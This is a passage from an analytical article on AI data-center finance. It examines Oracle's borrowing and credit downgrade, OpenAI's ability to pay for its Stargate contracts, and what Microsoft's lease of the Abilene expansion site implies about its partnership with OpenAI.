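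Crusoe may even have preferred Microsoft. According to Euronext, Microsoft's debt is less than one year of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA), while Oracle's was 4.3 times its EBITDA at the end of May 2026. A developer can expect to borrow more, and more cheaply, with Microsoft as its tenant than with Oracle. If Crusoe did prefer Microsoft, Oracle's withdrawal was partly Crusoe's choice, which would also explain why Crusoe and Nvidia seem to have approached Meta so early. However, no one has reported that Crusoe turned Oracle down.

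### Oracle in March 2026

Oracle's accounts show why lenders were cautious. Its free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, was deeply negative by the end of February. Three quarters earlier it had been close to zero, according to Gerut (2026), in *Oracle blows investors away with 22% ‘hyper growth’*.

| Measure | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and other borrowings, end of February | $134.6 billion, up from $92.6 billion nine months earlier | Value The Markets |
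| Capital spending, nine months to February | $39.2 billion, up from $12.1 billion a year earlier | Value The Markets |
| Cash from operations, previous 12 months | $23.5 billion | Oracle |
| Free cash flow, previous 12 months | minus $24.7 billion | Gerut |
| Contracted future revenue (the order backlog) | $553 billion | Oracle |

The borrowing and spending figures are from Value The Markets' *Oracle Q3 Revenue Surges 22% Amid Strong Cloud Growth*, a summary of Oracle's filing, and the backlog is from Oracle's March 10 results (Oracle, 2026). Oracle did not disclose how much of the backlog OpenAI owed. If the backlog included the whole $300 billion contract, OpenAI's share was 54%.

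S&P rated Oracle BBB, two steps above the junk grades that many cautious investors avoid. Moody's gave it the equivalent grade, Baa2, with a negative outlook, and warned that Oracle relied on payments from very few AI companies, according to AllMind, a news aggregator.

Oracle was also facing the shareholder suit over its disclosures. The plaintiff accuses the company, several officers and a director of violating securities law in connection with a fall in the share price. Such suits often follow large falls, so this one is better evidence of investors' losses than of the state of Oracle's finances.

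Yet Oracle could still raise large sums. In February it announced plans for up to $50 billion of debt and equity, and within days it had raised $30 billion, with more orders than it could fill. Fortune (2026) reports that Yuri Seliger and Sohyun Marie Lee of Bank of America welcomed the plan because Oracle expected to do all its borrowing for the year in a single bond sale, so investors would know how much debt to expect. The article contrasts them with Lisa Shalett, who had worried about Oracle's debt.

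The success of Oracle's bond sale is consistent with the slow sale of data center loans. Oracle's bonds trade widely, and thousands of funds can each buy a small amount. The loans for a single campus are harder to sell and depend on a building that doesn't exist yet.

Oracle also argued that it didn't need to borrow for its newest contracts, under which customers prepay for chips or supply their own. Chief financial officer Doug Kehring called this "the uncoupling of CapEx with capital requirements from Oracle", as quoted by Gerut. By June the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware came to $75 billion, according to Oracle (2026). But the $300 billion contract with OpenAI dates from 2025, before Oracle began to emphasize these terms, and is presumably the main reason Oracle had to borrow so much.

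Melissa Otto of S&P Global Visible Alpha, a research service, told Gerut before the results that the balance sheets of the large cloud companies were "very good with the exception of Oracle". She put Oracle's debt at three to four times its equity, depending on the definition.

Oracle's shares fell only 1.2% on the day of the Abilene news. They rose nearly 10% in after-hours trading on March 10, after strong results. In one week of December 2025, when Oracle raised its spending forecast by another $15 billion, they fell 14%, to 45% below their September high, according to Fortune (2025). Investors evidently cared much more about Oracle's total spending than about one site.

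### Can OpenAI pay Oracle?

Oracle's debt would matter less if OpenAI's payments were certain. Zitron argues that OpenAI cannot pay and that Stargate will therefore "kill Oracle".

Zitron puts the cost of 7.1 gigawatts of data centers for a single customer, OpenAI, at about $340 billion. OpenAI expected to lose more than $167 billion by the end of 2028, according to The Information, even with annual revenue above $100 billion. It has also promised large sums to Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras. Zitron calculates that OpenAI needs $852 billion in revenue and new funding by the end of 2030 to pay its computing suppliers, including at least $200 billion from investors within three years.

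Zitron thinks the deal would be bad for Oracle even if OpenAI paid, because Nvidia's yearly upgrades would make the chips obsolete before Oracle had recovered their cost. If Oracle's share price then collapsed, it could keep falling, because co-founder Larry Ellison has, by Zitron's estimate, more than $20 billion of personal loans secured on Oracle shares.

More cautious observers share the central worry. When S&P lowered Oracle's rating in July, it called OpenAI a "key credit risk" that accounted for about half of Oracle's backlog, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*. If OpenAI collapsed, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare data centers for their own products, but Oracle has much less work of its own to put in them.

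#### The cost

Zitron's total looks too high. At Darling's $44 million per megawatt, 7.1 gigawatts would cost $312 billion, or about $240 billion if that is facility power. More importantly, Zitron's total includes the buildings, which Oracle pays for only gradually, through rent.

A rough calculation from Zitron's own inputs gives a better estimate of Oracle's margin. He expects the 7.1 gigawatts to bring Oracle about $75 billion a year in revenue, or $375 billion over five years. The chips would cost about $213 billion. Rent and electricity, at the rate Oracle estimated for Abilene, would add $63 billion, leaving about $99 billion. Interest on the chips at 6% would reduce that by $35 billion to $64 billion, depending on how fast Oracle repaid the debt, and staff and repairs would reduce it further.

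Oracle could make a small profit if OpenAI paid in full and on time, but a year's delay could use up much of it. The 2024 estimate of the rent is probably too low for newer sites with their own gas plants. But the calculation also assumes that the chips are worthless after five years, which looks too pessimistic given the higher prices Oracle was getting for renewals in September.

#### The revenue

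On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year) was close to $50 billion at the end of September, while investors had been circulating a figure of about $70 billion. Oracle's shares fell 6% during the day, five times as much as on the day of the Abilene news, according to a CNBC count cited by Cape Fear Advisors.

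The $20 billion gap between the two figures for OpenAI's revenue comes from a difference in accounting, not from lost sales. Its rival Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners as revenue and OpenAI does not, so investors had raised OpenAI's figure to make the two companies comparable. Both figures can be right, but the lower one is more useful for judging whether OpenAI can pay Oracle, because the cloud partners presumably keep a good part of the difference.

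OpenAI's revenue was still 77% higher than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that growth slowed in the first half of the year and picked up after the company released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. His account gives some support to the reports of missed targets in the spring, when the expansion talks had just failed.

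OpenAI can easily afford its current payments to Oracle. Zitron expects the whole Abilene campus to bring Oracle about $10 billion a year, and Oracle had delivered three quarters of the campus by September, so OpenAI was paying perhaps $7.5 billion a year, or 15% of its revenue. The 4.5-gigawatt agreement would cost an average of $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current revenue, but most of those buildings aren't finished and OpenAI presumably doesn't pay for them yet.

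Whether OpenAI can afford the $60 billion therefore depends on how fast its revenue grows. If revenue keeps rising by 77% a year, it will reach about $157 billion by September 2028, around when the last of the campuses should be nearly finished, and the $60 billion will be 38% of it. If growth slows to 40%, revenue will be $98 billion and the share will be 61%. OpenAI also has other suppliers to pay, so with slower growth it would need investors to cover a large part of its costs for years.

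Zitron puts the bill at $852 billion, almost the same as the $856 billion in OpenAI's July forecast, although the two figures cover somewhat different costs. He and OpenAI disagree about whether customers and investors will supply the money.

Gil Luria of the investment firm DA Davidson was more confident in April. He called Oracle well placed, just behind Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and thought OpenAI's funding round and the continuing shortage of computing power had eased earlier concerns about demand. He thought the main risk was that Oracle might not deliver what it had sold, Benzinga reported.

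### Raising money after March

Both companies raised more money, but Oracle's credit got worse. On July 9 S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one step above junk. S&P estimated that Oracle's yearly cash deficit could grow from nearly $24 billion to $42 billion, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had also raised its estimate of Oracle's capital spending from $60 billion to $95 billion.

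Burning cash was fairly common by then. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow for all six of the largest cloud companies in 2026 and 2027. Oracle differs because it started with more debt and depends heavily on one customer.

A weak credit rating also has costs beyond higher interest. Weeks before the downgrade, Oracle sued Wisconsin's utility regulator over new credit requirements for data center operators, according to the Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service. One of the two Vantage campuses is in Wisconsin.

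In early November Oracle raised another $20 billion, about half from shares and half from debt (Faisal, 2026, *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded*). Oracle had said in March that it expected to issue no bonds in 2026 beyond its February plan, and in June it again said it expected no more debt that year. Oracle may just have found good terms, but more likely it needed more money than it had thought in the spring.

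Oracle said on November 20 that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI" and that any reports to the contrary would be wrong (Dina 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Its shares rose by up to 3.3% in after-hours trading. Oracle expects positive free cash flow from December 2027, when the second half of its fiscal year 2028 begins.

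Oracle's statement is plausible, but "fully funded" means only that Oracle has arranged the money to build, not that the money was cheap or that OpenAI will pay for the result. The funding includes vendor financing, in which suppliers lend to a buyer or let it pay later, and Oracle didn't say how much.

The table compares the main forecasts with events so far. The Morgan Stanley forecast comes from its credit analysts, quoted by Benzinga. The last row is from *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026). Dubitsky wrote in December 2025 that Oracle risked becoming the largest company ever to fall from investment grade to junk.

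| Who | Forecast | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seliger and Lee, BofA, February | One bond sale covers Oracle's borrowing for the year | Oracle sold about $10 billion more debt in November |
| Morgan Stanley, April | Oracle needs over $100 billion more through early 2028 | Oracle says it is fully funded, partly by suppliers |
| Luria, April | Delivery is the main risk | Abilene is about half a year late and nearly complete |
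| Zitron, April | Abilene will not be finished before April 2027, and OpenAI cannot keep up its payments | Abilene is ahead of his forecast, and OpenAI is still raising money |
| Dubitsky, December 2025 | Oracle may fall to junk | S&P cut it by one step, to the lowest investment grade |

Dubitsky still thinks Oracle's rating is about six steps too high. He puts its debt at 9.3 times earnings, more than double the 4.3 given by the usual calculation. If both ratios use the same earnings figure, he is counting about $150 billion of leases and purchase commitments as debt. Counting a lease as debt is reasonable if Oracle can't get out of it, but it makes Oracle look worse than a company that owns its buildings unless that company's figures are adjusted in the same way. Kevin Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, also argued that S&P was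 too generous.

OpenAI received $11 billion from investors on November 6, in a round that valued it at $1.25 trillion and could bring in up to $9 billion more, Deutscher reported, citing Bloomberg's sources. The $11 billion would pay for about two months of the Oracle contract at its average rate. The valuation matters more, because it lets OpenAI raise that sum by giving up less than 1% of the company. OpenAI could raise much more if investors stayed willing, but that is quite uncertain, since the company doesn't plan to go public until 2027.

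The terms offered for the expansion in March may still have been hard. OpenAI had plenty of cash that month too, from a funding round that grew to $122 billion, and the talks failed anyway. Shareholders profit if OpenAI succeeds, but someone who lends against a 15-year lease gets at most the agreed interest and may lose the loan if the company fails. OpenAI could therefore attract shareholders easily and still seem a risky tenant to lenders. Nvidia partly guaranteed OpenAI's Ohio lease, which suggests that lenders did have such doubts.

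The later fundraising makes it unlikely that OpenAI or Oracle was close to running out of money. Both had access to tens of billions of dollars before and after March. If financing ended the talks, the obstacle was the price or the guarantees for this site, or the banks' limits on their exposure to Oracle.

By November investors were pricing Oracle's debt as though it were already junk. Insuring it against default cost about 3% of the amount insured per year, up from under 0.6% a year earlier, Dubitsky writes. An $18 billion loan for Oracle's New Mexico campus was trading at 90 cents on the dollar. Since that loan also depends on an Oracle lease at a campus built for OpenAI, its price is the closest public indication of how lenders would see an Oracle-leased expansion at Abilene. But the price dates from eight months later, after the downgrade and during a dispute over a gas pipeline in New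 Mexico, so lenders in March would probably have asked for a smaller discount.

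## Did Microsoft's lease show that it and OpenAI were parting?

Microsoft's lease at Abilene is poor evidence that it and OpenAI were parting. Microsoft was short of data centers and had good reason to rent the site regardless of its relationship with OpenAI. The two companies did loosen their partnership in 2025 and 2026, but through published agreements that are much easier to interpret than a lease. They also continued to depend on each other for a great deal of money.

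In the Associated Press article of March 27, 2026, O'Brien wrote that the companies were "increasingly pursuing AI development separately" even though they would now share a tract of land. He based this on Microsoft having once been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and added that Microsoft still held about 27% of OpenAI. Fortune republished the article under a headline that called the lease "a telling sign of how far they've drifted apart". The article doesn't support that headline, because O'Brien presented the shared location as a contrast with the business relationship rather than as evidence of drift.

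### From exclusive supplier to one of several

The exclusive partnership began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). A news article reposted by Newsfilter describes the early terms more narrowly, as a commitment to move some of OpenAI's services exclusively to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in total.

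The 2024 plan for the existing Abilene campus fits this arrangement, because Oracle would have subleased the site to Microsoft and OpenAI would have used it only through Microsoft.

On January 21, 2025, the day OpenAI announced Stargate, Microsoft (2025) exchanged its exclusivity on new computing capacity for a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before taking it to another supplier. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity of its own, mainly for research and training. In return, OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure, and its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software use its models for a fee, remained exclusive to Azure. Oracle could now supply OpenAI at Abilene without going through Microsoft.

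So the clearest change at Abilene itself came more than a year before Microsoft's lease. Comparing the 2024 plan for the existing campus with Oracle and OpenAI's eventual arrangement is a better way to look for signs there that Microsoft and OpenAI were drifting apart.

Microsoft also seems to have decided at about that time not to build everything OpenAI asked for. In early 2025 analysts at TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped plans for about 2 gigawatts of data centers in the United States and Europe, partly because it did not want to support more of OpenAI's training. Their figure is an estimate based on industry contacts. Google and Meta took over some of that capacity. The episode resembles Abilene, but with Microsoft rather than OpenAI giving up the capacity.

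#### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. On October 28, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it supported the change and would hold roughly 27% of the new company, a stake it valued at about $135 billion. Its share had been 32.5% before OpenAI's latest funding rounds.

The companies also revised their commercial terms. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. The new terms let OpenAI run products other than its API on any cloud, and allowed Microsoft to pursue, alone or with other partners, artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work.

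Jason Ader of the investment bank William Blair wrote that Azure would "have to compete for more of OpenAI's workloads", according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025). But BNP Paribas thought the $250 billion should reassure investors who feared that Microsoft was leaving huge sums to its rivals. The bank guessed that most of the money would pay for running finished models, not training new ones.

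Microsoft's right of first refusal was still in force in September 2025, when OpenAI and Oracle announced the possible expansion at Abilene. Microsoft may have waived it, or its January approval of extra training capacity may have covered the site. The right no longer existed by March 2026, so when OpenAI and Oracle gave up the land, Microsoft had no special claim to it and had to approach Crusoe like any other prospective tenant.

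### The quarrel over Amazon

The two companies did have a dispute in early 2026, over who could sell OpenAI's products. In February, OpenAI made Amazon's cloud the only outside distributor of Frontier, its platform for building and managing AI agents, and agreed to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. In return, Amazon planned to invest $50 billion (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

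Microsoft considered suing both companies because it thought the deal might infringe its exclusive rights, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Quartz (2026). The October agreement kept API products on Azure and allowed other products to run anywhere, but it left room for disagreement over which rule covered a platform for agents. Customers buy the platform as a finished product, but its agents repeatedly call OpenAI's models, much as a customer's own software does through the API.

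Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises" about the Amazon deal but took no legal action, and Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on April 27. Crusoe announced Microsoft's campus in March, between the Amazon deal and the amendment. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has connected the site with the dispute, though the timing could suggest that they were drifting apart. Renting the site would not have helped Microsoft in the dispute, because Amazon's deal didn't depend on Abilene and OpenAI had already turned the land down.

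OpenAI was also warning investors that Microsoft provided a substantial part of its financing and computing, and that a change in the partnership could hurt its business, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *What OpenAI’s IPO Risk Disclosure Really Tells Us About Microsoft’s Position* (2026). The article appeared on March 24, the same day as Bloomberg's report of the lease. Companies routinely list such risks, so the warning doesn't mean that OpenAI expected a break, but it does suggest that OpenAI still needed Microsoft and that a break would have hurt it.

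### The agreement of April 27, 2026

The amended agreement ended most of the partnership's remaining exclusivity. The table compares the terms Microsoft announced in April with the earlier ones.

| Subject | Before | From April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI sells its products | API products only on Azure until AGI; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud |
| Azure's position | Exclusive for the API | Primary cloud partner; products appear there first, with an exception |
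| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Share of revenue that Microsoft pays OpenAI | Payments continued | No payments |
| Microsoft's shareholding | Major shareholder | Major shareholder |

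The first row lists the largest concession. Microsoft had been the only cloud company that could sell access to OpenAI's models through an API, which gave businesses a reason to choose Azure over Amazon or Google. But OpenAI already had agreements with both rivals, so Foley judged that Microsoft was mostly giving official approval to what was happening anyway.

In return, OpenAI must release its products on Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs. Read strictly, this requires both conditions, which is odd because a company that can't do something has no choice to make. Foley takes it to mean "unable or unwilling", which is probably the intention. Microsoft could then let a product launch elsewhere if supporting it would take too many chips, which could happen often while Microsoft is short of computing capacity.

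The license still matters to Microsoft even though it is no longer exclusive, because Microsoft can keep building OpenAI's models into its own products until 2032. Two days after the announcement, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that the technology the company gets from its partnerships is "obviously free to us for a long time" (Microsoft, 2026). But OpenAI can now license the same technology to Microsoft's competitors.

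The payment terms help Microsoft because it no longer pays OpenAI anything from its own sales of OpenAI's models, and because OpenAI can't end its payments early by reaching AGI. They help OpenAI by giving its payments a fixed end date and a cap, which is $38 billion according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) expects OpenAI to reach the cap around 2028, and argues that without the cap OpenAI could not generate more cash than it spends before its computing bills peak.

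Microsoft's announcement does not limit these payments to revenue that OpenAI earns on Azure. If the contract has no such limit either, Microsoft gets a share even when a customer uses a model running on Oracle's computers at Abilene. As a shareholder, Microsoft also benefits when OpenAI grows, whichever cloud company supplies the chips. It therefore has much less reason than an ordinary competitor to mind OpenAI's use of the buildings next door.

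Analysts at Directions on Microsoft, the research firm where Foley works, disagreed about what the new terms meant. Wes Miller called them partly an acknowledgment that neither company was clearly in the lead anymore. David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and could now choose the best models from any supplier, while OpenAI would have to be the best to attract cloud providers. Both interpretations suggest a looser partnership, and neither depends on what happened at Abilene.

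None of the published clauses covers where OpenAI may rent computing power. The companies had settled that in October 2025, when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. The announcement doesn't mention the $250 billion Azure commitment, but Hood was still reporting on OpenAI's Azure commitments two days later. The $250 billion commitment was still in place in October 2026, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

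### More revenue and more rivalry since April

OpenAI has paid Microsoft more since the amendment. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its arrangements with OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the following quarter, Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its total revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). That is two thirds more than its quarterly average for that fiscal year.

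At that rate Microsoft would earn $40 billion a year from OpenAI, whose own annualized revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Microsoft's $10 billion includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments, so not all of it is for computing. Even so, OpenAI probably spent more on Azure in those three months than it was paying Oracle in a year for the finished part of the existing Abilene campus, which was perhaps $7.5 billion.

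Microsoft depends on OpenAI too. About 70% of its AI revenue comes from OpenAI, according to an analysis of its filings described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026). Hood said in July that nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue came from customers other than the leading AI developers. Both figures can be true because most of the cloud business has nothing to do with AI models.

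Other changes do support the idea that the companies are becoming rivals. On Microsoft's July earnings call, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described more than a dozen new in-house models, including the company's first reasoning model. He said one of its coding models performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks, at much lower cost (Microsoft, 2026). He also said Microsoft was designing its products so that it could replace any model with another. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* that the AI chief told staff in October that the company had trained a model better than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power.

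Microsoft has an interest in making its own models look good, and doing well on common spreadsheet tasks is easier than replacing OpenAI. But it would have little reason to train those models if it expected to rely on OpenAI forever. OpenAI has also gained another powerful shareholder in Amazon, which completed its $50 billion investment and holds roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

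Microsoft's order backlog is a more precise sign of where OpenAI is placing new business. According to Microsoft, the backlog was $625 billion in January 2026, and OpenAI accounted for about 45% of it, or $281 billion. By the end of June it had risen to $678 billion, but Hood said all the growth since March came from customers other than the leading AI developers. OpenAI was using up its existing Azure contract that spring without adding enough to make it grow. In August it signed its huge lease with SB Energy in Ohio, and in November it ordered more computing from TensorWave.

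Still, the two companies continued to work together on technology. OpenAI's models run on Maia 200, Microsoft's own AI chip, and ChatGPT uses a Microsoft service to find information on the web. Nadella mentioned both on the July call where he also promoted Microsoft's competing models. OpenAI looks more like a very large customer than a departing partner, though it also buys from other suppliers and Microsoft appears to be preparing to compete with it.

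### What do the neighbors share?

At Abilene the two companies share a developer and a location, and apparently little else.

| | OpenAI, on the existing campus | Microsoft, on the expansion site |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Crusoe | Crusoe |
| Tenant | Oracle | Microsoft |
| Contract for the computers' use | OpenAI with Oracle | None needed for Microsoft's own work |
| Main power supply | Regional grid | Its own 900-megawatt plant |
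| On-site gas plant | 350 megawatts, described by Oracle as backup | Part of the main supply |
| Owner of the chips | Oracle | Microsoft |

The plants might buy gas from the same pipeline, and a regional gas shortage could affect both. But a grid outage would not by itself cut off Microsoft's buildings, and a fault in Microsoft's plant would not cut off OpenAI's. Neither company has announced a link between their networks. Microsoft could build one, since two clouds can exchange data over any distance, but neighboring sites are not linked automatically.

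Who owns the land is less clear. Lancium is Crusoe's landlord at Abilene and may well collect rent for both campuses. Epoch AI writes that Microsoft "acquired" the expansion site, while Bloomberg and Reuters reported that Microsoft was renting it. Renting is more likely, because Crusoe is still developing the site. When Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the "owner", it means the owner of the chips.

Sharing a developer creates some common risk. If Crusoe ran out of money or its cooling design failed, both campuses could suffer. Microsoft's project might also compete with OpenAI's last buildings for Crusoe's staff. Crusoe gave a later completion date for those buildings in the same announcement as Microsoft's campus, which could suggest that Microsoft's project had delayed them. However, crews were only clearing Microsoft's land that spring, while OpenAI's buildings were waiting for electrical and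 cooling work, which is done by different specialists.

Microsoft needed nothing from OpenAI to sign its lease. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI had never rented the expansion site, so it had no lease to transfer and no right to approve a tenant. Crusoe negotiated with Microsoft directly, after talking to Meta. If Meta had taken the site, it would also have become OpenAI's neighbor, and probably nobody would have concluded anything about its relations with OpenAI.

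### Microsoft was short of capacity

Microsoft told investors throughout 2026 that it had more demand than it could serve, and it had been describing this shortage for months before the site became available. The shortage explains the lease more simply than a quarrel with OpenAI does.

Foley's (2025) *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings* reported that in October 2025 Microsoft's executives expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reported that they also planned to double the company's data center footprint within two years. On January 28, two months before the lease, Hood again said that demand exceeded supply. In April she expected the company to remain constrained "at least through 2026", six months past the earliest end date the executives had given in October. In July she called the imbalance "relatively extreme".

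The shortage forced Microsoft to choose who got its new chips. Hood said in January that the company's own products, such as the AI assistant Copilot, came first, followed by research, while Azure's customers got what was left. If Microsoft had given Azure all the AI chips it installed in the second half of 2025, she said, Azure would have grown by more than 40% instead of 39%. Copilot was still getting chips ahead of Azure customers in July, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026).

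A cloud company would rather blame slow growth on a lack of computers than on a lack of customers, so these statements need checking, and Azure's revenue is a reasonable test. If customers had been scarce, new data centers would have stood partly empty and growth would have slowed. Instead, as Microsoft added about a gigawatt of capacity per quarter, Azure's growth rose from 39% in the last quarter of 2025 to 40%, then 43%, then 48% in the quarter to September 2026, when revenue was $33.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*).

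The Abilene lease is ordinary next to this expansion. Microsoft opened 88 data centers in the year to June 2026, and the 900 megawatts at Abilene are a little less than it was adding every three months. It was also renting other large sites. Hood reported $4.7 billion of finance leases (the kind that count as capital spending) for January to March 2026 and $5.6 billion for April to June, mainly for large data center sites. Microsoft reportedly gave up 2 gigawatts in early 2025, enough to cover the Abilene campus twice, so its earlier caution probably made the later shortage worse.

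#### The campus opens after the shortage was supposed to end

The main weakness of this explanation is that Microsoft's campus can't help with a shortage in 2026, because its first building won't open before the second half of 2027. Microsoft must have expected to need the capacity then too.

Microsoft's lease is a little surprising, because Nadella had said in a podcast that he expected too much computing capacity and falling prices by 2027 or 2028, and looked forward to renting cheaply. The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind* mentions the remark in its report on the lease. If Nadella was confident of this, Microsoft could have waited and rented a finished building from a developer in trouble.

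Nadella may have changed his mind as the shortage dragged on. Microsoft may also have got a good price because Crusoe had just lost its expected tenant, but the rent isn't public and Meta's interest would have pushed it up. Or Nadella may have expected a surplus of chips while large sites with a power supply stayed scarce, in which case it would make sense to secure the site early and buy the chips later.

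Hood's answer in July to a question about overbuilding fits this third possibility. She said that land and buildings were a smaller part of Microsoft's costs and that the company could change the timing of much of this work. Chips and other processors are the largest part, and Microsoft can order them on shorter notice, so it would buy fewer if demand fell. About two thirds of its capital spending that quarter went on such equipment.

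Microsoft has less of this flexibility at a campus it rents than at one it builds. Once Crusoe hands over the buildings, Microsoft will presumably owe rent even if it leaves them empty. But it could still avoid most of the $25.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates the whole campus will cost. It also has many more uses for an empty building than Oracle does, including Copilot, its own model training and thousands of Azure customers. The lease was therefore fairly low-risk for Microsoft, even if Nadella still thought a surplus was likely. He evidently had past booms in mind, since on the July call he mentioned 1873, when a financial panic followed heavy investment in American railroads.

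Microsoft's total capital spending is a poor guide to whether its demand for data centers has since changed. It spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. In July it had also lowered its forecast for the calendar year from about $190 billion to $175 billion, but only because it began to assume that buildings last 25 years instead of 15. That change keeps more of its leases out of the capital spending figure, so Microsoft may rent just as many data centers and report less spending. Depending on its terms, the Abilene lease might not appear in the figure.

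### Could OpenAI end up using Microsoft's buildings?

The shortage of capacity and the partnership with OpenAI overlap as explanations, because OpenAI is Azure's largest customer. Microsoft needed more data centers in 2026 partly because OpenAI had promised to buy so much from it. So although OpenAI turned down the land, Microsoft may still have rented it to supply OpenAI, either from that site or by freeing capacity elsewhere.

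OpenAI's commitment to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services would easily cover Microsoft's campus. At the price per gigawatt in OpenAI's contract with Oracle, the campus's 672 megawatts of IT power would cost about $9 billion a year, or $45 billion over five years. The commitment would pay for more than five such campuses over that period. If Microsoft charged more per megawatt for newer chips, it would pay for fewer, but one campus would still take only a fraction of the money.

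Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the "likely" user. Its page cites no contract or statement about who will use the campus, so this seems to be an inference from the lease. Epoch AI may be right if Microsoft keeps the campus for Copilot or its own models. Anthropic is another possible user, since it too has promised to buy Azure services. Microsoft had also invested in Anthropic, and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in the quarter to June.

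Microsoft may not have decided yet who will use the Abilene chips. Hood has described its data centers as "fungible", meaning that Microsoft can move capacity from one use to another. In January, however, she said that the company had already sold much of its new AI chip capacity for most of the chips' useful life, including to some of its largest customers. If Microsoft buys the Abilene chips for a particular contract, their user will be settled before they arrive, but if it buys them for general use, it could switch them between OpenAI and other customers from month to month.

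Some of OpenAI's reasons for refusing the site would no longer apply if it used the site through Azure. It would not have to sign a 15-year lease through Oracle or accept a copy of the Blackwell buildings, and it could use the new chips as part of purchases it had already promised to make. The campus was smaller than those in Shackelford County or New Mexico, but that would hardly matter for running ChatGPT.

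#### What does the lease add?

Microsoft would probably have rented the site almost regardless of how close it was to OpenAI, so the lease is weak evidence about whether they were parting. Microsoft would have wanted the buildings for OpenAI if the companies were as close as in 2023, and would have needed them for Copilot, Anthropic and its other customers if they had separated completely.

Microsoft's lease is slight evidence against the view that OpenAI still gets its data centers through Microsoft, since the two companies evidently planned separately at the same location. But the October agreement had already ruled that view out. The companies' agreements also give dates and terms, including the end of Microsoft's right of first refusal and a license that runs until 2032. The lease adds nothing to these, because its price, length and intended use were not published.

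How Microsoft uses the buildings once they open would be more informative. If it filled them with its own model training and OpenAI's part of the Azure backlog kept shrinking, Fortune's headline would have more support than it did in March 2026. If Microsoft used them to serve ChatGPT, OpenAI would be using computing capacity at both of the adjoining sites, supplied by Oracle at one and Microsoft at the other.
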